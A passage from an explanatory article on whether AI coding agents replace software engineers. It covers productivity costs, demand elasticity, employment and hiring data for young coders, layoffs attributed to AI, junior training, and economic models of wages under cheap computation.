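*Illustrative limits for an engineer who costs $240,000 a year. METR's 18% saving in time allows 22% more work in the same hours.*

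The top row is an upper bound, and the true gain in Chen and Stratton's data could be close to zero. Their measure already reflects the time engineers spend on review. METR's measure doesn't include the time colleagues spend reviewing, so a company would have to subtract that cost before comparing the gain with the bill.

At $2,400 a day, an engineer on this pay would have to finish three and a half times as much work as before. None of these studies found a gain close to that large. But they mostly describe tools from before the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's own completion rates for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

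As with the expenditure horizon, a company that spends right up to the break-even bill saves nothing. If $30 a day gives an engineer most of a 12% improvement, spending the other $85 makes sense only if it produces at least $85 of extra work and reviewers have time to check that work.

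## Judging whether agents replace software engineers

If each engineer's output rises 12%, a company with 100 engineers can release more software or do last year's work with about 89 people. The choice depends on how much more software its customers will buy, which no test of an agent can measure.

### Tasks, projects and jobs

Someone who says that agents replace engineers may mean that an agent can do a task engineers used to do, that a company needs fewer engineering hours per project, or that fewer people have jobs as engineers. Either of the first two claims can be true while the next is false.

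An agent that writes all of a project's code saves only the time that engineers used to spend writing it. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites earlier studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on coding. If the share is 30%, the agent saves at most 30 hours of a 100-hour project. If engineers need 15 hours to check its code, it saves 15. The company may use the saving to start a project it couldn't afford before, and keep as many engineers as it had.

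Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call software development a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which engineers decide what to build, write it, then test it and take responsibility for it. They think agents have reduced the work of writing code but left deciding and delivering largely unchanged.

### Substitutes within a task, complements across tasks

Economists often analyse automation with a task model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. It treats production as a set of tasks, some of which machines can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives a version for AI in which the amount of a task that gets done is

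X = L + Q/α

L is hours of human work, Q is the amount of computation, and α is the computation needed to replace one hour of human work. People and computation are therefore substitutes within the task. If no amount of computation is enough, α is infinite and only people can do the task.

Tasks are often complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Code is worth little until someone tests it, so a company that produces more code needs more testing. Automating one task therefore reduces the hours people spend on it but can increase the hours they spend on others. It also makes the product cheaper, so the company may sell more and need more of every task that people still do. Automation can also create new tasks, such as supervising agents.

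*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) uses bank tellers as a historical example. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work, but the number of US tellers stayed roughly level from about 1980. The machines made branches cheaper to run, and changes in regulation also encouraged banks to open more of them, each with a few tellers. But if tellers had kept their old share of bank jobs, their number would have grown dramatically.

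### How much more software people will buy

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.5%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the total hours of human work are

H = h × p^(−ε)

where h is the hours needed per unit of software, p is the price, ε is the elasticity, and h, p and H all equal 1 before the company uses agents.

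Suppose agents cut the hours per unit by 40%, so h is 0.6. The price also falls by 40% if labour was the only cost, the agents cost almost nothing to run, and competition passes on the whole saving. But if a unit used to take $100 of labour and now takes $60 of labour and $20 of inference, the price falls by only 20%.

| Elasticity of demand | Price falls 40% | Price falls 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −23% | −33% |
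| 1 | no change | −25% |
| 1.5 | +29% | −16% |

*Change in total human hours when each unit of software needs 40% fewer.*

At an elasticity of 1, a 20% price cut raises sales by 25%, which isn't enough to make up for a 40% cut in hours per unit. Total hours would stay level only at an elasticity of about 2.3.

Cheaper inference can therefore protect engineers' jobs once agents have taken over part of the work. In the example, the agent does $40 of labour for $20. If it did that work for 6% of the human cost, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-5 that included failed runs, inference would cost $2.40 per unit. At an elasticity of 1, engineers' hours would then fall by 4% instead of 25%. High profits limit the price cut in the same way as expensive inference. If the agents cost nothing but the company keeps half of the $40 saving, the price again falls by only 20%.

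Nobody has a reliable estimate of the price elasticity of demand for software. In *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) argues that demand has been elastic for decades. US software output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so employers needed more developers. But output also grows when businesses move more of their work online, even if prices stay the same, so these growth rates don't show how much demand responds to price. Bessen calls the recent data only suggestive.

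Demand can also stop growing much when prices fall. In textiles, automation eliminated most of the labour per yard of cloth during the 19th century, but employment still grew because people bought so much more cloth. By the middle of the 20th century, people had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts brought little extra demand. Narayanan and Kapoor think software is nowhere near that point, unlike food, since people can eat only so much more when prices fall.

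Crane and Soto expect demand to respond more in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products. Companies could therefore cut engineering hours first and hire again years later, which matters for anyone who needs a job now.

### More engineers, but slower growth

The number of software engineers in the United States has continued to rise. Bessen counts a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

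Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, ask whether employment of coders would have risen faster without AI. They use the government's monthly household survey and define coders as everyone in an occupation that relies heavily on programming, about 5.7 million people in late 2022. Coder employment grew about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards.

Part of the slowdown could come from trouble in the industries that employ coders. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculate how many coders there would be if they had kept the same share of jobs in each industry. Suppose an industry grows from 100 workers to 110 and its coders increase from 40 to 41. With a constant share it would have 44 coders, so the shortfall is three. Relative to this benchmark, growth in coder employment slowed by about 3.2 percentage points a year, which comes to roughly 500,000 coder jobs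 over three years.

Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many people who would have become coders found other work and the method leaves out jobs that higher productivity may have created elsewhere. The estimates also depend on which occupations count as coding. When the researchers made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, roughly half of the estimates stopped being statistically significant. The gap between actual and expected employment widened mainly from mid-2024, which would fit a response to better coding models. However, a formal test for a change in trend dates it to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

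Job listings are a rougher measure of demand. According to Crane and Soto, listings for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, then stayed mostly flat until a recent small rise. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that US software listings were up 15% by October 2026, led by senior and AI-related roles. A 15% rise from half of the old level would still leave listings more than 40% below it, though the old level came from an unusual hiring boom. Not every listing leads to a hire, and AI makes it easier for employers to advertise jobs they may never fill.

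### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor examined three of the best-known layoffs of 2026. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, cited AI. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April and gave AI as the main reason, but an activist investor had already demanded savings. About 150 of those jobs were in one division and covered many kinds of work, which would be surprising if AI had replaced programmers across the company. The press linked Intuit's 3,000 cuts in May to AI, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

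New York State asks companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether AI played a part. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none said yes. By late May 2026, one company had said yes, and its 46 workers made up about 0.2% of the 25,000 affected. The state relies on companies to report this themselves, so the true share could be higher.

People can also lose their jobs because of AI before it can do their work. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made them because of AI they were already using. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe a misleading story. The workers lose their jobs either way, but cuts made in anticipation are weak evidence of what agents can do, and a company that expected too much may have to hire again.

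Some companies also shrink because AI replaces their product. Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, laid off staff as customers turned to chatbots. Engineers at such companies can lose their jobs even if no agent can do their work.

A company can reduce its staff without layoffs. If 10% of its engineers leave each year and it hires nobody, it will have 27% fewer engineers after three years. This hurts the people it would have hired, many of them young.

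### Companies are hiring fewer young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in records from ADP, which handles payroll for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

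Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups.

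The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because young workers in exposed jobs left or lost their jobs more often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the steepest decline in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, and no similar decline where people mostly use it to support their own work.

These figures cover many occupations, including customer service. In *A proposal*, the software blogger Seldo (2026) reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 is down nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while hiring of senior engineers has continued to grow. Seldo also cites Anthropic's statement that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the engineers it hires. A company could report the same fall without hiring fewer juniors, if it hired 27 among 100 engineers one year and 27 among 300 the next.

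### Testing other explanations

Several other things changed for young workers in the same years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of them by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways.

| What the comparison allows for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
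| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

*Employment growth for ages 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations, minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, November 2022 to June 2026.*

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. The Stanford policy institute SIEPR cites two papers which found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall between those dates. But allowing for interest rates barely changes the gap between these occupations and others, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. The measure of interest-rate sensitivity may understate the effect on software companies, because it comes from earlier rate changes that mainly affected industries producing goods.

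Controlling for education makes the largest difference, shrinking the gap by half or more. The estimates that control for all three factors are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, which would make employers less willing to hire them. Or AI may be best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't separate these explanations.

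Over-hiring during the pandemic explains some of the fall but probably not all of it. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. It has since dropped by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 below where it started. Over-hiring is a more convincing explanation for the software industry. Crane and Soto find that total employment in the industries that use many coders is about where its growth before the pandemic would predict. But over-hiring across an industry doesn't explain why coders became a smaller share of its staff.

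A tax change is harder to rule out. From 2022, American companies had to spread their deductions for research and development, which usually included developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking them at once. Hiring a developer therefore raised a company's tax bill in the first year. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown in industries with few coders, where the rule should matter less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap for young workers even after they left out technology firms and computing occupations. The tax rule therefore probably didn't cause the whole pattern, but these findings don't show how much it contributed to the decline in software itself.

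The ADP payroll sample also isn't representative of the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, the two figures were much closer, at 23 and 21 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

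### Why Danish workers show no effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched each person's answers to monthly government records up to December 2024. They compared how earnings and hours changed when workers and workplaces adopted chatbots with how they changed among those that hadn't. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for early-career jobs.

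Employers added tasks such as overseeing AI and integrating it into their systems. Some people who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average pay.

The Danish records end before coding agents became widely useful, but timing can't explain the whole difference, because the American gap was already large in 2024. The two studies also compare different things. If every employer in an occupation hires fewer graduates because it expects AI to do their work, the American comparison between occupations will pick up the change, but the Danish comparison between workplaces that use chatbots and those that don't could miss it. Danish employers may also have behaved differently.

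### Who trains the next senior engineers

A company usually loses money on a new engineer at first. Suppose a graduate costs $120,000 in the first year, takes up $20,000 of senior engineers' time and does routine work worth $90,000. The company invests $50,000 in the hope of having a good engineer later. If agents can do the same routine work for $10,000, the graduate's work saves the company only $10,000, and the investment rises to $130,000. The graduate can then leave for a rival that paid for none of the training.

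Each company can save money by leaving the training of junior engineers to others, but if they all do, the industry will run short of senior engineers. The shortage would develop slowly. Suppose an industry hires 100 juniors a year, each of whom becomes senior after five years and stays for another 25, so there are 2,500 seniors. If it starts hiring 20% fewer juniors, the number of seniors won't change for five years. After ten years, it will have fallen by 100, or 4%. When rising pay for seniors persuades companies to train people again, the new juniors will take another five years to become senior.

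Experience may protect senior engineers because much of what they know isn't written down. An engineer who has seen a payment system fail repeatedly may know which warning to take seriously, even if no document explains why. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find faster employment growth among experienced workers in occupations that rely on such knowledge. Juniors gain it by doing the routine work that companies now give to agents. Working with an AI assistant may not replace that practice, since the junior engineers who had one in Anthropic's trial understood less of what they had built.

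Seldo's more hopeful explanation for the fall in junior hiring is that employers don't yet know how to tell who will be good at deciding what to build and directing agents to build it. Companies used to choose graduates with coding tests, which now measure something agents can do. The design company Canva has replaced an interview on computer science fundamentals with one in which candidates must use AI. Better interviews could help hiring recover if poor selection is the main obstacle, but they won't be enough if the main obstacle is that routine work no longer pays for training.

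### Compute as a limit on pay

A future shortage would raise senior engineers' pay only if agents still couldn't do their work. An employer that can buy an hour's worth of work as computation has no reason to pay a person more for it. If the work takes α units of computation and each unit costs A, the wage w can't stay above

w ≤ A × α

Suppose agents can do an hour's worth of routine debugging for $30 and of diagnosing system failures for $90, with failed runs and checks included in both prices. An engineer who can only debug can't earn more than $30 an hour for long, but one who can do both will move to diagnosing failures and can earn up to $90. In Restrepo's model, people end up doing the work that would take the most computation to replace.

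This limit applies to all work only under two strong assumptions: that AI can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computation keeps growing without bound. While chips are scarce, companies will use them where they save the most money and leave other work to people, even if agents could do it. Restrepo expects pay for each skill to adjust gradually when chips are the constraint. If chips are plentiful and only the AI's ability is missing, pay can drop suddenly once a new model can do the last task that still required a person.

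In Restrepo's model, total wages stay at least as high as in an economy without AI, because workers could always produce things the old way among themselves. But labour's share of income approaches zero. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computation. If machines supply another 100, workers receive half of all income. If machines supply 10,000, workers receive about 1%, even though their pay hasn't changed.

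Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are less optimistic about wages. In their model, people work with other kinds of capital, which makes them more productive and raises their pay. Once machines can do every task, people lose that advantage and wages collapse. Wages can even fall before then, if automation frees workers faster than investment creates equipment for them to use. The results differ partly because Restrepo's guarantee compares wages with those in an economy that has no computation. It also depends on nothing else being scarce. If people and data centres compete for limited land or energy, workers can't simply go back to the old way of producing.

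Korinek and Suh expect owners of computing power to earn very high returns at first, while it is scarce, and the same return as on any other investment once there is enough of it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises their main scenario, in which AI can do all human work within 20 years. In that scenario, labour and compute earn equal returns after wages collapse.

### When the remaining human work gains value

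The opposite argument is that cheap computation makes people more valuable as long as some of the work still requires them. In the earlier formula for code and review, if code and human effort start out equal and only the code increases tenfold, an extra hour of human effort adds about two and a half times as much to finished output as before. If the software still sells for the same price, companies would be willing to pay reviewers far more.

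This argument holds even if chips are plentiful. Unlimited free code would make reviewers even more valuable, provided that agents couldn't review it. If an agent could do an hour of a reviewer's work equally well for $20, the premium would disappear and reviewers could earn at most $20 an hour.

The long-run disagreement is about whether agents will always leave some valuable work to people. In Korinek and Suh's model, AI can eventually do every human task if the tasks have a maximum difficulty, but wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect expect the second case. They argue that once agents can make a decision well, every competitor can make it equally well, so companies look for an advantage in harder decisions, and that this process has no limit. The employment record up to mid-2026 supports their claim that AI hasn't replaced engineers,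 but it can't establish their claim that AI won't, which depends on people remaining better than agents at each new level of difficulty.

They also argue that society can require a person to take responsibility for software even if agents could do the work, just as it may reserve the work of judges for people. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, if enough jobs remain reserved for people. But such rules would have to cover a great deal of work to protect today's engineers. If a law required one engineer on a team of ten to approve each release of a banking app, that engineer would keep their job, but the bank could still manage without the other nine.
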